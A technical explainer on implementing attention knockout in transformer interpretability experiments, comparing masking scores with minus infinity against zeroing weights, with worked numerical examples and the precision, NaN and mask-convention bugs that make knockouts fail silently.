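# Implementing attention knockout in transformers: ways of masking and how they fail silently

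## What is attention knockout, and where can an attention edge be cut?

Attention knockout is a method for studying how information moves inside a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and only its attention layers carry information between token positions. To test whether an answer depends on one of these transfers, an experimenter runs the model on the same text with and without the transfer blocked and compares the outputs. If blocking it makes the right answer much less probable, the answer depended on that transfer.

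Attention knockout is harder to implement than to describe. A model computes attention in several steps, code can intervene at any of them, and the choice of step affects what the experiment measures. Some attempts block nothing, but the program still runs to the end.

### One attention layer, step by step

A transformer keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each position in the text. The vector starts out representing only the token at that position and its place in the sequence. Each layer then adds to it, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. Within a layer, attention adds information from other positions, and a feed-forward network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) adds the result of processing each position separately.

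The attention part consists of several heads that run side by side. A head multiplies every position's vector by three learned matrices, which gives each position a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys determine how much one position reads from another, and the values are what it reads. If $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values, one row per position, a head computes

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}} + M\right), \qquad \text{head output} = A\,V\,W_O,$$

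where $d_k$ is the length of a key, $M$ is a mask and $W_O$ is a learned output matrix. The core of the formula comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer.

Each row of the formula corresponds to one position that does the reading, called the query position $r$. Any position it might read from is called a key position $c$. The head takes the dot product of the query vector at $r$ and the key vector at $c$, then divides by $\sqrt{d_k}$ to keep the numbers from growing with the vectors' dimension $d_k$. The result is the attention score for that pair.

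Next the head adds the mask entry $M_{rc}$, which is 0 if $r$ may read from $c$ and minus infinity if it may not. $M$ is called an additive mask because the head adds it to the scores. Models that write text from left to right already need a causal mask, which holds minus infinity wherever the key position comes after the query position, so that no token can read from a later one.

The softmax then raises $e$ to the power of each score after masking and divides each result by the sum over its row. The resulting attention weights are nonnegative and sum to one. A masked position gets no weight because $e^{-\infty}$ is zero. The head averages the values with these weights and multiplies the result by $W_O$, and the layer adds the sum of all head outputs to the residual stream at $r$. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes a head as reading from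 the residual streams at the current and earlier positions and writing to the one at the current position.

Suppose the third token of a four-token text has attention scores of 2, 1, 0 and 5. The causal mask replaces the 5 with minus infinity because the fourth token lies in the future. The exponentials are then 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 0, which sum to 11.11, so the weights are 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 and 0. If the values were the single numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, the weighted average would be about 1.42, with no contribution from the fourth token even though it had the highest score before masking.

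An attention edge connects a query position to a key position it reads from, in one head of one layer. Each cell of $A$ that the causal mask leaves open is one edge. A ten-token text has 55 edges in each head of each layer, including each position's edge to itself.

### Five places to intervene

Code can interfere with this computation at five points, and they differ in how finely they cut:

1. The keys and values. Overwriting the key or value at position $c$ changes what every query position reads from $c$, so on its own this is too blunt to remove a single edge.
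2. The scores. Code can replace the score for one pair $(r, c)$ with minus infinity before the softmax. This removes one edge in one head.
3. The mask. Writing minus infinity into $M_{rc}$ has the same arithmetical effect, because any finite score plus minus infinity is minus infinity. The practical difference is that many models build the mask outside the attention layer and pass a single copy to all heads.
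4. The weights. Code can set $A_{rc}$ to zero after the softmax. The edge is gone here too, but the rest of the row stays as it was, whereas a cut before the softmax rescales the remaining weights, as *WISH* (2026) derives for a head in a vision-language model.
5. The layer output. By now each head has mixed all the values into one vector. Zeroing the output at $r$ removes everything that $r$ read in that layer, with no way to single out one source.

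### The definition and the first experiment

The standard definition comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. It uses the third place on the list. To stop position $r$ from reading position $c$ after layer $\ell$, they set

$$M^{\ell+1,\,j}_{rc} = -\infty \quad \text{for every head } j = 1, \dots, H.$$

The index is $\ell+1$ because layer $\ell+1$ takes the output of layer $\ell$ as its input. The cut covers all $H$ heads, so no head in that layer can transfer information along the edge.

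Geva and colleagues' (2023) description of attention knockout is less precise than their formula. They call it "zeroing-out all the attention edges" between two positions, and a programmer working from that phrase might well zero the weights after the softmax, which is a different intervention. They also state the condition on the two positions as $r \le c$. This looks like a slip, since their causal mask already blocks every edge with $c > r$, and the condition taken literally would leave only a position's edge to itself to cut. The names for the positions also vary between papers. Geva and colleagues call the position that attends the "source" and the position it attends to the "target", while Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct or Mediated?*, use the two words the other way round. The terms "query position" and "key position" make clear which is which.

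In the 2023 experiment, Geva and colleagues studied how a model recalls a fact. Given the words "Beats Music is owned by", a model should continue with "Apple". The subject is "Beats Music", and the remaining words express the relation. The prediction forms at the last position, so information about both must reach that position. The researchers used GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, and GPT-J with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. For each model, they collected queries that it answered correctly without intervention (1,209 for GPT-2 and 1,199 for GPT-J). The effect of a cut is hard to interpret when the model was already wrong.

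They then blocked the last position from reading the subject tokens. In separate runs, they blocked it from reading the non-subject tokens or itself. Each cut covered a window of adjacent layers, 9 in GPT-2 and 5 in GPT-J, and they moved the window through the whole depth of the model. They measured the relative change in the probability of the original answer, so a 60% drop could mean a fall from 0.50 to 0.20.

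Blocking the subject tokens in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability by up to 60%. Some of that drop comes from blocking the first token of the text, whatever it is. Blocking the other tokens lowered the probability by 35–45%, at earlier layers. Geva and colleagues concluded that the last position takes in the relation first and the subject later. They distinguish knockout, which tracks how information moves between positions, from causal tracing, an older method that locates information by perturbing the input and checking which internal states restore the original prediction.

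### Why the cut spans several layers

Cutting an attention edge at a single layer can achieve little because the residual stream carries forward what earlier layers added. If the last position reads the subject at layers 18, 19 and 20, a cut at layer 19 alone leaves in place what arrived at layer 18, and layer 20 can read the subject again. Geva and colleagues list this leakage as a limitation and block a range of layers because of it. They also tried windows of 1, 5, 9, 13, 17 and 21 layers. In GPT-2, blocking the relation tokens produced no significant change with a single-layer window but a clear effect with wider ones, so a single-layer test would have wrongly suggested that those edges did not matter.

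A wider window cuts more edges, which makes the drop larger but also makes it harder to tell which layer was responsible. A window also doesn't block transfers in earlier layers, or information that reaches the last position through a third token. There is no agreed width. *Instruction Anchor* (2026) uses windows of three layers, *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses groups of four, and Zhang and colleagues slide a window of five. *VLA-Trace* (2026), which studies models that control robots, gives the same reason for using windows as the 2023 paper.

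By 2026, researchers were applying knockout to vision-language, audio-language, video and robot-control models, and *From Vision to Language* (2026) calls it an "established" methodology. A cut can also correct a model's errors. In *Back to the Question*, Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026) gave the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL one relevant image and five irrelevant ones. They wrote minus infinity into the additive mask in layers 9 to 17 so that text tokens could not attend to the irrelevant images. This corrected 47% of the failures those images had caused, but made 5% of the previously correct answers wrong.

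### Hooks and silent failures

Researchers usually do this with hooks rather than by rewriting the model. A hook is a function attached to a point in a model that can read or replace the tensor (the array of numbers) passing through it. PyTorch, the software library in which most open models run, provides several kinds. *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook* attaches a hook to every module of a network at once. The hook runs after each module computes its output, and if it returns a value, that value replaces the output.

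Another kind of hook, the pre-hook, runs before the module and can change its inputs. *Why Can't They Remember?* (2026), a study of how audio models recall earlier turns of a conversation, uses a pre-hook on the attention module of a chosen layer. The hook edits only the last query position's row of a four-dimensional mask (batch, head, query position, key position). The same hook can also strengthen an edge. Adding $\log 2$ to a score doubles that key's weight relative to the others in its row.

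Hooks depend on the details of the model they attach to. Geva and colleagues' code finds modules by name, and the names differ between models (one MLP matrix is `c_fc` in GPT-2 and `fc_in` in GPT-J). The notes to the code say that a user who switches models need only adjust the names in the hooks. That was reasonable advice for GPT-2 and its close relatives, but many later models also compute attention differently, so adjusting the names may not be enough.

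A silent failure is an intervention that runs without an error but does not do what the experimenter reports. PyTorch hooks allow this because a hook may return nothing, in which case the original output passes on unchanged. If an experimenter computes an edited copy of the output but doesn't return it, the hook runs at every layer and the program finishes normally, but the model behaves exactly as it would have without the hook. Python raises no error, since all the tensors have the right shape, and the output is still a valid set of probabilities.

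Silent failure is especially dangerous for knockout because "no change" is a legitimate result. *From Senses to Decisions* (2026), a study of audio-visual models, takes a near-zero change in probability to mean that the blocked pathway "is not necessary". But the change is also zero when the code fails to cut the edge. Partial failures are even harder to notice. A cut that reaches only half the heads may give a smaller drop, and a cut that removes more edges than intended may give a larger one, and both can be mistaken for findings.

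*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-4B on a task about locating shapes, where the model scored 100% with the image and 24% without it. Three separate knockouts blocked attention from the image to the last token, from the image to the text tokens, and from the text tokens to the last token. Each changed accuracy by 0.0 points. The model clearly needed the image, so either the information had more than one route or the knockouts were never applied, and the shapes task alone can't show which. On another dataset, Controlled CLEVR, the same three knockouts lowered accuracy by 9.6, 41.2 and 6.9 points, which is good evidence that the knockout code was working.

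Correct code can also leave edges uncut. In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) blocked access to the image only after a model had written a given number of answer tokens. If the cut is set to begin after 64 tokens and the answer ends after 40, no edge is cut, but the unchanged answer is still included in the average. They therefore count a knockout as applied only if the run cut at least one of the targeted edges, and they base their conclusions on settings where this was true of every response.

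## Does setting a score to minus infinity do the same as zeroing a weight?

Both operations remove the chosen edge, but only setting the score to minus infinity before the softmax also rescales the other weights in the row. Zeroing the weight after the softmax gives the same result only if the code then renormalizes the row, so that the remaining weights sum to one.

All the variants can be compared on one small example, in which a query position can read from four keys with scores of 2.0, 1.5, 0.8 and −0.3. The exponentials are 7.39, 4.48, 2.23 and 0.74, which sum to 14.84, so the attention weights are about 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. If the values are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, their weighted average, which is the head's output before the matrix $W_O$, is 1.75. The experimenter wants to cut the edge to key 2.

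### What a cut before the softmax does to the other weights

Write $s_k$ for the score of key $k$ and $Z$ for the sum of the exponentials over the row. Before any cut, the weight on key $k$ is

$$A_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{Z}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad e^{s_k} = A_k Z.$$

Now block a set $R$ of keys by setting their scores to minus infinity. Their exponentials become zero, so the denominator loses exactly those terms. If $B = \sum_{j \in R} A_j$ is the total weight the blocked keys had, the new denominator is

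$$Z - \sum_{j \in R} e^{s_j} = Z - \sum_{j \in R} A_j Z = Z\,(1 - B).$$

Each remaining key keeps its own exponential, so its new weight is

$$A'_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{Z\,(1-B)} = \frac{A_k}{1-B}.$$

*WISH* gives this proof for the case where $R$ is a set of image tokens. Because $1-B$ is also the total weight on the keys outside $R$, dividing by it is the same as zeroing the blocked weights and renormalizing the row. Every remaining weight grows by the same factor, so the ratios among them don't change: $A'_k / A'_m = A_k / A_m$. Together, the remaining weights gain the weight $B$ that the blocked keys lost.

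In the example, $B$ is 0.30, so the remaining weights grow by a factor of 1/0.70, or about 1.43, and the row becomes 0.71, 0, 0.21 and 0.07. Key 1 still has 3.3 times the weight of key 3. The factor would be 10 if the blocked keys had held 90% of the weight, and 100 if they had held 99%.

The weights in the formula have to come from the same forward pass as the cut. If a knockout covers several layers, the cut in the first knocked-out layer changes the residual stream, which changes the scores in the next. Rescaling weights saved from an uncut run therefore gives the right row only in that first layer.

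### Zeroing without renormalization

If the code only sets the weight on key 2 to zero, the row becomes 0.50, 0, 0.15 and 0.05. These weights sum to 0.70 instead of 1, so the head no longer computes an average of the values. Its output is always $1-B$ times the output from setting the score to minus infinity before the softmax. Here it is 1.15, which is 70% of 1.64.

| Operation on key 2 | Weights | Total | Output |
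|---|---|---|---|
| No cut | 0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.75 |
| Score set to minus infinity | 0.71, 0, 0.21, 0.07 | 1.00 | 1.64 |
| Weight zeroed, row renormalized | 0.71, 0, 0.21, 0.07 | 1.00 | 1.64 |
| Weight zeroed only | 0.50, 0, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.70 | 1.15 |
| Score set to 0 by mistake | 0.65, 0.09, 0.20, 0.07 | 1.00 | 1.68 |

Zeroing alone lowers the output by 0.60, and the cut before the softmax lowers it by only 0.11. The difference comes from the weight that the other keys receive. *WISH* separates the two effects in a formula for the drop $\Delta$ in a model's logit (the raw score for a word) when one head can no longer read the keys in $R$:

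$$\Delta \approx \sum_{j \in R} A_j G_j \;-\; \frac{B}{1-B} \sum_{k \notin R} A_k G_k,$$

where $G_k$ is the gradient of the logit with respect to the weight on key $k$. The first sum is the effect of removing attention from $R$, and it is all that zeroing alone would produce. The other term is the effect of handing that attention to the remaining keys. For the head output in the example, $G_k$ is just the value at key $k$ and the formula is exact. Removal lowers the output by 0.604, redistribution gives back 0.497, and the net drop is 0.107.

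For a real logit, the formula is an approximation because it estimates a large change from a gradient, but it is accurate at least when the logit comes from the layer that contains the head. *WISH* reports tests of the formula against exact knockouts of one head at a time in six vision-language models. The estimated and measured drops ranked the heads almost identically, with a median rank correlation of at least 0.9994 in every model.

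### Which question does each version answer?

Setting a score to minus infinity before the softmax shows what the head would output if it could not read that position. Zeroing the weight after the softmax, without renormalizing, shows how much the value at that position contributed while everything else the head read stayed fixed. Both are reasonable to measure, and one effect can be large when the other is small.

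The main argument for zeroing alone is that it leaves the other weights unchanged. If key 2 is cut before the softmax, the model's answer may change because key 2 is gone or because the weight on key 1 has risen by 43%. With zeroing, effects also add up within a head. Cutting key 2 lowers the output by 0.60, cutting key 3 lowers it by 0.45, and cutting both lowers it by 1.05. Cutting them before the softmax lowers the output by 0.11 and 0.22 separately, but by 0.48 together.

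*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) argues for leaving the attention pattern intact. Its method, Value Zeroing, replaces one token's value vector with zeros in every head of a layer and measures how much the layer's output changes at another position. If the code does this only for the query position under study, the head output is the same as after zeroing the weight without renormalizing. The paper objects to removing a token from the layer's input instead, because that changes the queries and keys and therefore the attention weights. Setting a score to minus infinity has part of the same problem, since it also changes the weights on the other tokens.

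Value Zeroing was tested on sentences in which a single word determines the correct grammatical form of another, such as "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne". In the language model BERT, it identified the deciding word better than the other methods tested, and raw attention weights did worse than random scores. None of the other methods masked scores before the softmax, so the result supports Value Zeroing as a measure of contribution but doesn't show that it is better than masking.

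There are two arguments on the other side that I find harder to dismiss in an experiment about information flow.

On its own, zeroing a weight after the softmax doesn't fully disconnect the key, because the key's score is still in the softmax denominator and so still scales the weights on every other key. If key 2's score rises from 1.5 to 3.0, the output after zeroing falls from 1.15 to 0.56, even though key 2's weight is zero in both cases. If key 2's score is instead set to minus infinity before the softmax, the output is 1.64 whatever the original score was.

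Zeroing also removes whatever the values have in common. If we add 10 to all four values in the example, making them 11, 12, 13 and 14, zeroing key 2's weight lowers the output by 3.62 instead of 0.60, while setting its score to minus infinity still lowers the output by 0.11. A component shared by every key carries no information specific to key 2, so a large drop after zeroing doesn't necessarily mean the edge carried much information.

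The two edits had different effects in π0.5, a model that turns images and instructions into robot movements. In *Beyond the Sink Interpretation*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) applied each edit to the first input token and compared the planned actions with those of an unedited run that had the same observation and random noise. Across 15 starting states, zeroing the token's value changed the actions by a median of 0.238 (a root-mean-square difference in normalized units), while masking its score changed them by 0.036. Replacing the value with the first token's value from a different observation changed the actions by only 0.003. The actions therefore depended on some such value being present, but hardly on what was specific to the observation.

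The choice of edit also changed how often the robot succeeded. Out of 250 simulated episodes, it completed 107 without an edit, 116 with the score masked and 140 with the value zeroed. Only the gain from zeroing is clearly larger than chance would produce, and it fell from 13 percentage points to 6 in a repeat run. An experimenter can't rely on the two edits agreeing, though they sometimes do. For two other tokens, at the start and end of the planned action sequence, masking and zeroing changed the success rate by almost the same amount, 3.2 and 2.8 points.

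The size of the immediate change does not predict the size of the final one either. Zheng and colleagues measured how much each edit to the first token changed the attention layer's own output, and there masking had the larger effect, 5.67 on average against 2.96 for zeroing. Later layers may have compensated better for the mask. The average leaves out rows in which the first token held nearly all the weight, and those rows may behave differently.

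Redistribution can also complicate a control experiment. In *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models*, Floro and Benedetto (2026) studied how models connect a cultural item, such as the Holi festival, with the identity it belongs to. In two or three heads per model, they blocked attention from the related identity's tokens to the item, which weakened their measure of the connection by 9–23% across eight models. As a control, they blocked the same attention from an unrelated identity's tokens, and the measure rose by 5–6% in the four instruction-tuned models. The blocked edges may have been working against the connection, but the rise could also come from the unrelated identity's tokens attending more to everything else after the cut. Zeroing the same weights without renormalization would help separate the two explanations.

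Floro and Benedetto also used a graded version of the cut. They took the head's output after the knockout and added back $\alpha$ times the difference between the normal output and the knocked-out one. An $\alpha$ of 0 is the full knockout, 1 is the normal model, and larger values strengthen the edge. In terms of weights, each targeted key gets $\alpha A_j$ and each other key gets

$$\frac{1-\alpha B}{1-B}\,A_k.$$

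Once $\alpha$ exceeds $1/B$, the other weights turn negative, which a softmax cannot produce. In the four-key example this happens when $\alpha$ is above 3.3, and at $\alpha = 5$, the largest value tried, key 2 would have a weight of 1.51. In Llama-3.1-8B, the measured connection dropped at $\alpha = 3$ instead of growing. Negative weights are one possible reason, and checking the heads' attention weights would confirm it or rule it out.

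### Setting the score to 0 by mistake

A key with a score of 0 still gets attention, because the exponential of 0 is 1. Its weight is 1 divided by the sum of the exponentials, as *AtMan* (2023) points out in its discussion of token suppression. In the example, the sum becomes 11.36 and key 2 keeps a weight of about 0.09. The output falls from 1.75 to 1.68, which could be mistaken for a small but real knockout effect.

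When a blocked score is mistakenly set to 0 instead of minus infinity, it is usually because someone multiplied the scores by a mask of ones and zeros, which would have been correct for the weights. Zeroing a key vector, for instance in the stored keys that a model reuses while generating text, also sets its scores to 0, because the dot product of any query with a zero vector is 0.

Setting a score to 0 can even strengthen the edge. Key 4 has a score of −0.3, so setting it to 0 raises its weight from 0.050 to 0.066. The same happens to any key with a negative score, so an experiment that "blocks" many such keys will make the model attend to them more. The safe way to reduce attention is to add $\log f$ to the score, with $f$ between 0 and 1; an $f$ above 1 strengthens the edge. *AtMan* also considers this modification. As $f$ goes to 0, the added term goes to minus infinity.

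### Precision, small constants, gradients and dropout

Zeroing a weight and renormalizing gives the same result as a cut before the softmax in exact arithmetic, but rounding can make the results differ. Suppose key 2 had a score of 20 instead of 1.5. It would hold all but about 0.00000002 of the weight. A cut before the softmax still gives 0.71, 0, 0.21 and 0.07, because the blocked score never enters the sum. Code that zeroes and renormalizes has to compute those numbers from the other three weights, which are now tiny. In the 16-bit format float16, all three round to zero, and the code divides zero by zero. In 32-bit arithmetic they stay above zero, but key 2's weight rounds to exactly 1, so code that computes $1-B$ by subtraction gets zero. Adding up the remaining weights avoids that error. The format bfloat16, common for large models, can represent very small weights, but its numbers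 just below 1 are about 0.004 apart, so subtraction fails at a smaller blocked weight than in 32-bit arithmetic.

The mask has to be applied before the softmax computes the largest score in the row, which implementations subtract from every score before taking exponentials to prevent overflow. *What Softmax Throws Away* (2026), which proposes a different way to normalize attention, gives an algorithm that takes this maximum over the unmasked keys only. The largest remaining exponential is then $e^0 = 1$, so the denominator can't get close to zero unless every key in the row is masked. If the maximum included the blocked score of 20, the other exponentials would be as tiny as the weights in the previous paragraph.

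Programmers often avoid dividing by zero by adding a small constant to the denominator or setting a minimum value for it (a floor). This is harmless when the remaining total is 0.70. But with a remaining total of 0.00000002 and a floor of $10^{-6}$, the "renormalized" row sums to only 0.02, so the code has in effect zeroed the weights without renormalizing them. *WISH* uses a floor of $10^{-6}$ in its estimate of the knockout effect. Zheng and colleagues instead excluded every query for which any head gave the first token more than $1-10^{-4}$ of its weight. That kept 97.2% of queries overall but only about half in layer 1, where attention to the first token was strongest. Excluding queries is more transparent than using a floor, but it discards the cases where the knockout matters most.

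Dividing by the remaining total also assumes that the row originally summed to one. Some models add an extra softmax entry that takes weight without supplying a value, so the weights on real tokens sum to less than one before any cut, as *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (2026) shows. Forcing them to sum to one would be wrong in these models.

The two operations also have different gradients, which matters when knockout is combined with a method that ranks tokens by their gradients. The derivative of the weight on key $k$ with respect to the score of a different key $j$ is $-A_kA_j$. In the uncut example, raising key 2's score lowers the weight on key 1 at a rate of 0.15. Setting key 2's score to minus infinity before the softmax reduces this rate to zero. Zeroing key 2's weight after the softmax leaves the rate at 0.15, because key 2's score remains in the denominator,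 so a gradient method may still assign importance to a key that the experimenter believes is disconnected. Renormalizing the remaining weights cancels this influence, apart from rounding error.

During training, dropout sets randomly chosen numbers to zero and divides the rest by the probability of being kept. Attention dropout usually does this to the weights right after the softmax, without renormalizing them. A model trained with it has therefore been trained on rows that don't sum to one, so zeroing weights without renormalizing is somewhat closer to its training conditions. Dropout should be off in a knockout experiment. If the model is still in training mode, dropout removes different random edges in the normal run and the knockout run, and code that renormalizes after dropout also cancels its scaling of the remaining weights.

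### Why "we zeroed the attention" is ambiguous

In the four-key example, "we zeroed the attention to key 2" could describe any of three experiments, which lower the output by 0.11, 0.60 or, with the score set to 0, 0.08. Such wording is common even next to a clear formula, as in the original definition by Geva and colleagues.

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) adopted both the method and the wording in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*. They trained a six-layer transformer to find paths through trees and used knockout to find positions that held intermediate results. Their text describes "zero-ing out the attention weights", but their formula sets a mask entry to minus infinity. They also write this entry as $M_{ab}$, although they are blocking a later position $b$ from reading an earlier position $a$. If the first index is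 the query position, as in Geva and colleagues' notation, the causal mask already blocks that entry, and code copied from the formula would have no effect.

Floro and Benedetto describe the operation more fully. They set the scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the weights zero afterwards and redistributes the attention to other edges. They call the scores "pre-softmax attention weights", but they give enough detail to reproduce the knockout despite this terminology, since they state where it happens and what becomes of the removed weight.

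## Which mistakes in the mask leave edges open or corrupt a row?

A mask leaves edges open if its values are in the wrong cells, or if the code that reads it interprets those values differently from the code that wrote it. It corrupts a row if it blocks every key in that row, because the softmax then has no keys to weight. A few of these mistakes raise an error and some produce undefined values, but most produce numbers that look normal.

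### Minus infinity or a large negative number?

Many programs block an edge with a large negative number instead of minus infinity. The usual choices are −10⁹ and the most negative finite number of the data type, which is about −3.40 × 10³⁸ in float32, −3.39 × 10³⁸ in bfloat16 and −65,504 in float16.

Some programs build masks with a multiplication that fails if the masking value is minus infinity. When a model processes texts of different lengths together, filler tokens called padding make them equally long, and a padding mask marks real tokens with 1 and padding with 0. On a forum run by Hugging Face, the company behind the Transformers library, bjlkeng (2023) asked why the model BERT seemed to add such a mask directly to the scores. A reply pointed out that earlier code first computes (1 − mask) times the data type's minimum, which turns each 1 into 0 and each 0 into a huge negative number.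 With minus infinity in that formula, every real token's entry would be 0 × −∞, which is undefined and which computers represent as NaN ("not a number").

A large negative number works as well as minus infinity if the row keeps at least one open key. The softmax subtracts the largest score in the row, and in float32 the exponential of anything below about −104 rounds to exactly zero. In the four-key example from the previous section, adding −10⁹ to key 2's score gives the same weights as adding minus infinity. A small constant such as −10 is riskier. It would leave key 2 with a weight of only 0.00002, but if key 2's score had been 15 instead of 1.5, it would keep 93% of the attention.

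Float16 can't represent −10⁹, so PyTorch's `masked_fill` raises an error when filling a float16 tensor with it. But converting a float32 mask to float16 silently turns any −10⁹ entries into minus infinity.

*VLA-Trace* describes its knockout as adding "a large negative mask" but writes minus infinity in its formula. The two have the same effect on any row with at least one open key, but different effects on a row with none.

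### What happens when two masks add up?

Programs often add a second mask to the causal one, so some cells are blocked twice. Two entries of −10⁹ sum to −2 × 10⁹, which is finite, while two copies of the data type's minimum overflow to minus infinity in all three formats. Neither result matters if the row has an open key. In a row without one, the keys blocked once have higher scores than the keys blocked twice and share all the attention.

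This happened in the text encoder of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. In *CLIPTextModel gives invalid output for zeroed attention mask*, jonatanklosko (2022) reported that a padding mask that blocked all seven tokens did not produce the expected equal weights. The causal mask had already blocked the future tokens, so adding the padding mask made their entries overflow to minus infinity, while the other entries stayed at the finite minimum. Attention therefore followed the causal pattern. The discussion concluded that most models have no well-defined output for such a mask, because additive masking assumes at least one open key.

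Replacing blocked scores instead of adding to them avoids the problem, because blocking the same cell again changes nothing. TransformerLens, a library for interpretability research, keeps scores where its causal mask is True and replaces the rest with minus infinity, according to the source code in its *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/abstract_attention.py* (2026).

### A row with every key blocked

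If a knockout blocks every key, the total blocked weight $B$ is 1, and the factor $1/(1-B)$ that normally rescales the remaining weights divides by zero. The result in practice depends on the mask values and the implementation. Suppose the query in the four-key example is the fourth of six tokens, and the two future tokens have values 5 and 6. The finite mask values in the table are added to the scores in float32.

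| How the code blocks the row | Weights on the six keys | Output |
|---|---|---|
| No knockout | 0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05, 0, 0 | 1.75 |
| −∞ everywhere, ordinary softmax | NaN | NaN |
| −∞ everywhere, NaN replaced by zero | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| −10⁹ everywhere | 0.17 on each | 3.50 |
| −10⁹ on past keys, −∞ on future keys | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0, 0 | 2.50 |
| −10⁶ on past keys, −∞ on future keys | 0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05, 0, 0 | 1.75 |

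If a mask sets every score in a row to minus infinity, softmax subtracts minus infinity from itself, which gives NaN. In eager attention, which computes scores and weights as ordinary tensors, the NaN enters the residual stream at that position and makes its key and value NaN in the next layer. Earlier tokens then become NaN too, even though the mask blocks them from reading that position, because NaN plus minus infinity is NaN and so is zero times NaN. The final probabilities are undefined, which is easy to notice if someone looks at them. But a program that only counts correct answers will record NaN as a wrong answer, so accuracy can drop to zero and look like a large knockout effect.

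**Uniform attention.** Adding −10⁹ to all six scores makes them equal, because float32 numbers near 10⁹ are 64 apart and scores such as 2.0 and 1.5 are lost to rounding. The head then averages all six values, including those of the two future tokens, which the position should never have access to.

Adding −10⁶ to every score in a row blocks nothing in float32. The spacing between float32 values near that size is only 0.0625, so the differences between the scores are almost unchanged. Softmax depends only on these differences, so the "blocked" keys keep nearly their original weights. In bfloat16 the spacing is 4,096, so the same line of code produces uniform attention.

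In float16, numbers near −65,504 are 32 apart, so adding a score between −16 and 16 to −65,504 leaves it unchanged. With a score of 20, the sum rounds to −65,472, and that key takes practically all the attention. With a score of −20, the sum overflows to minus infinity.

PyTorch's scaled dot-product attention function (SDPA) used to return NaN for fully masked rows. *Add a private _safe_softmax (#131060)* explains that users could discard the affected outputs, but the NaNs came back when they computed gradients. The change makes SDPA return zero for these rows, and *Update FlexAttention with masking semantic (#133373)* applies the same safe softmax to FlexAttention, PyTorch's tool for custom attention patterns.

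Current SDPA returns zeros for an emptied row if the mask blocks with minus infinity or a boolean, but it doesn't treat a row filled with −10⁹ as empty. The reference code in PyTorch's *torch.nn.functional.scaled_dot_product_attention* still uses an ordinary softmax, so copying it would bring back the NaNs. Requesting attention weights, as knockout experimenters often do, may also bring them back. TorchLean's *BugZoo*, a catalogue of faults from a project that formalizes neural networks in the proof language Lean, cites a PyTorch bug report about NaNs from fully masked heads when the weights are requested. Passing one emptied row through the installed version is a quick way to check its behavior.

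TransformerLens also produces zeros. After the softmax it replaces every NaN weight with 0, so the head attends to nothing at that position. This makes sense when every token is blocked on purpose, but the replacement applies to NaNs from any cause. TransformerLens runs its score hook after the causal mask, so future tokens already have scores of minus infinity. If the hook multiplies the scores by a lower-triangular matrix of ones and zeros, each future score becomes −∞ × 0, which is NaN. The softmax then turns every weight in that row into NaN, and the library replaces them with zeros. Every position except the last ends up attending to nothing, and no warning appears. PyTorch's safe softmax similarly returns a row of zeros instead of NaNs if a score overflows to plus infinity.

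### When does a knockout empty a row?

The first position's row is the easiest to empty because its only open edge leads to itself, so any cut that includes that edge empties the row. Code that blocks the first three tokens from reading themselves and each other empties all three rows. A start token at the front prevents this as long as the cut doesn't include it. Cutting only a later position's edge to itself doesn't empty its row, because its earlier keys stay open.

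*From Drop-off to Recovery* (Wu, Kim and Akata, 2026) comes close to this problem in an experiment on how a vision-language model corrects mislabeled image patches, such as a patch of ceiling first labeled "sky". In every layer, the experiment set the scores from all image patches to patches labeled "sky" to minus infinity, including each sky patch's score for itself. Hiding the wrong label helped the model correct its mistakes, and hiding the right one hindered it. The input begins with system tokens, which stayed readable and kept the rows from emptying. Patches run from the top left of the image to the bottom right, so sky patches may well come first, and with causal attention and no tokens before the image, they would have had no keys left.

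Padding can empty rows without any knockout. If padding comes before the text, a padding token has only padding to attend to, and the mask blocks all of it. For PyTorch versions before 2.5, *masking utils*, a file in Transformers, avoids NaNs by opening every edge in such rows. According to the code comments, this doesn't change the final result. That is true for padding because no real token attends to it, but if a knockout is added to the mask before this repair, a real token's emptied row may also get all its edges back, including those to future tokens.

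### Which value means "keep"?

Transformers accepts a four-dimensional mask, and Hugging Face's *Attention backends* gives two conventions for it. In a boolean mask, True keeps an edge and False blocks it. In a float mask, 0 keeps an edge and minus infinity blocks it. SDPA accepts both, but eager attention accepts only floats because it adds the mask to the scores.

Padding masks use a third convention, 1 for keep and 0 for block, and Hugging Face warns that reusing it in a float mask is a common mistake. A float mask is added to the scores. Adding 0 leaves a score unchanged and adding 1 raises it, so the mask blocks nothing. A boolean mask in eager attention has the same problem, because True is added as 1 and False as 0.

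Suppose an experimenter writes the row 1, 0, 1, 1 to block key 2 in the four-key example. Three pieces of code can read it in three ways:

| Code that reads the row | Effect | Weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDPA, as booleans | Blocks key 2 | 0.71, 0, 0.21, 0.07 | 1.64 |
| Eager attention, as booleans or floats | Adds 1 to the scores of keys 1, 3 and 4 | 0.62, 0.14, 0.19, 0.06 | 1.69 |
| PyTorch's MultiheadAttention, as booleans | Blocks keys 1, 3 and 4 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 2.00 |

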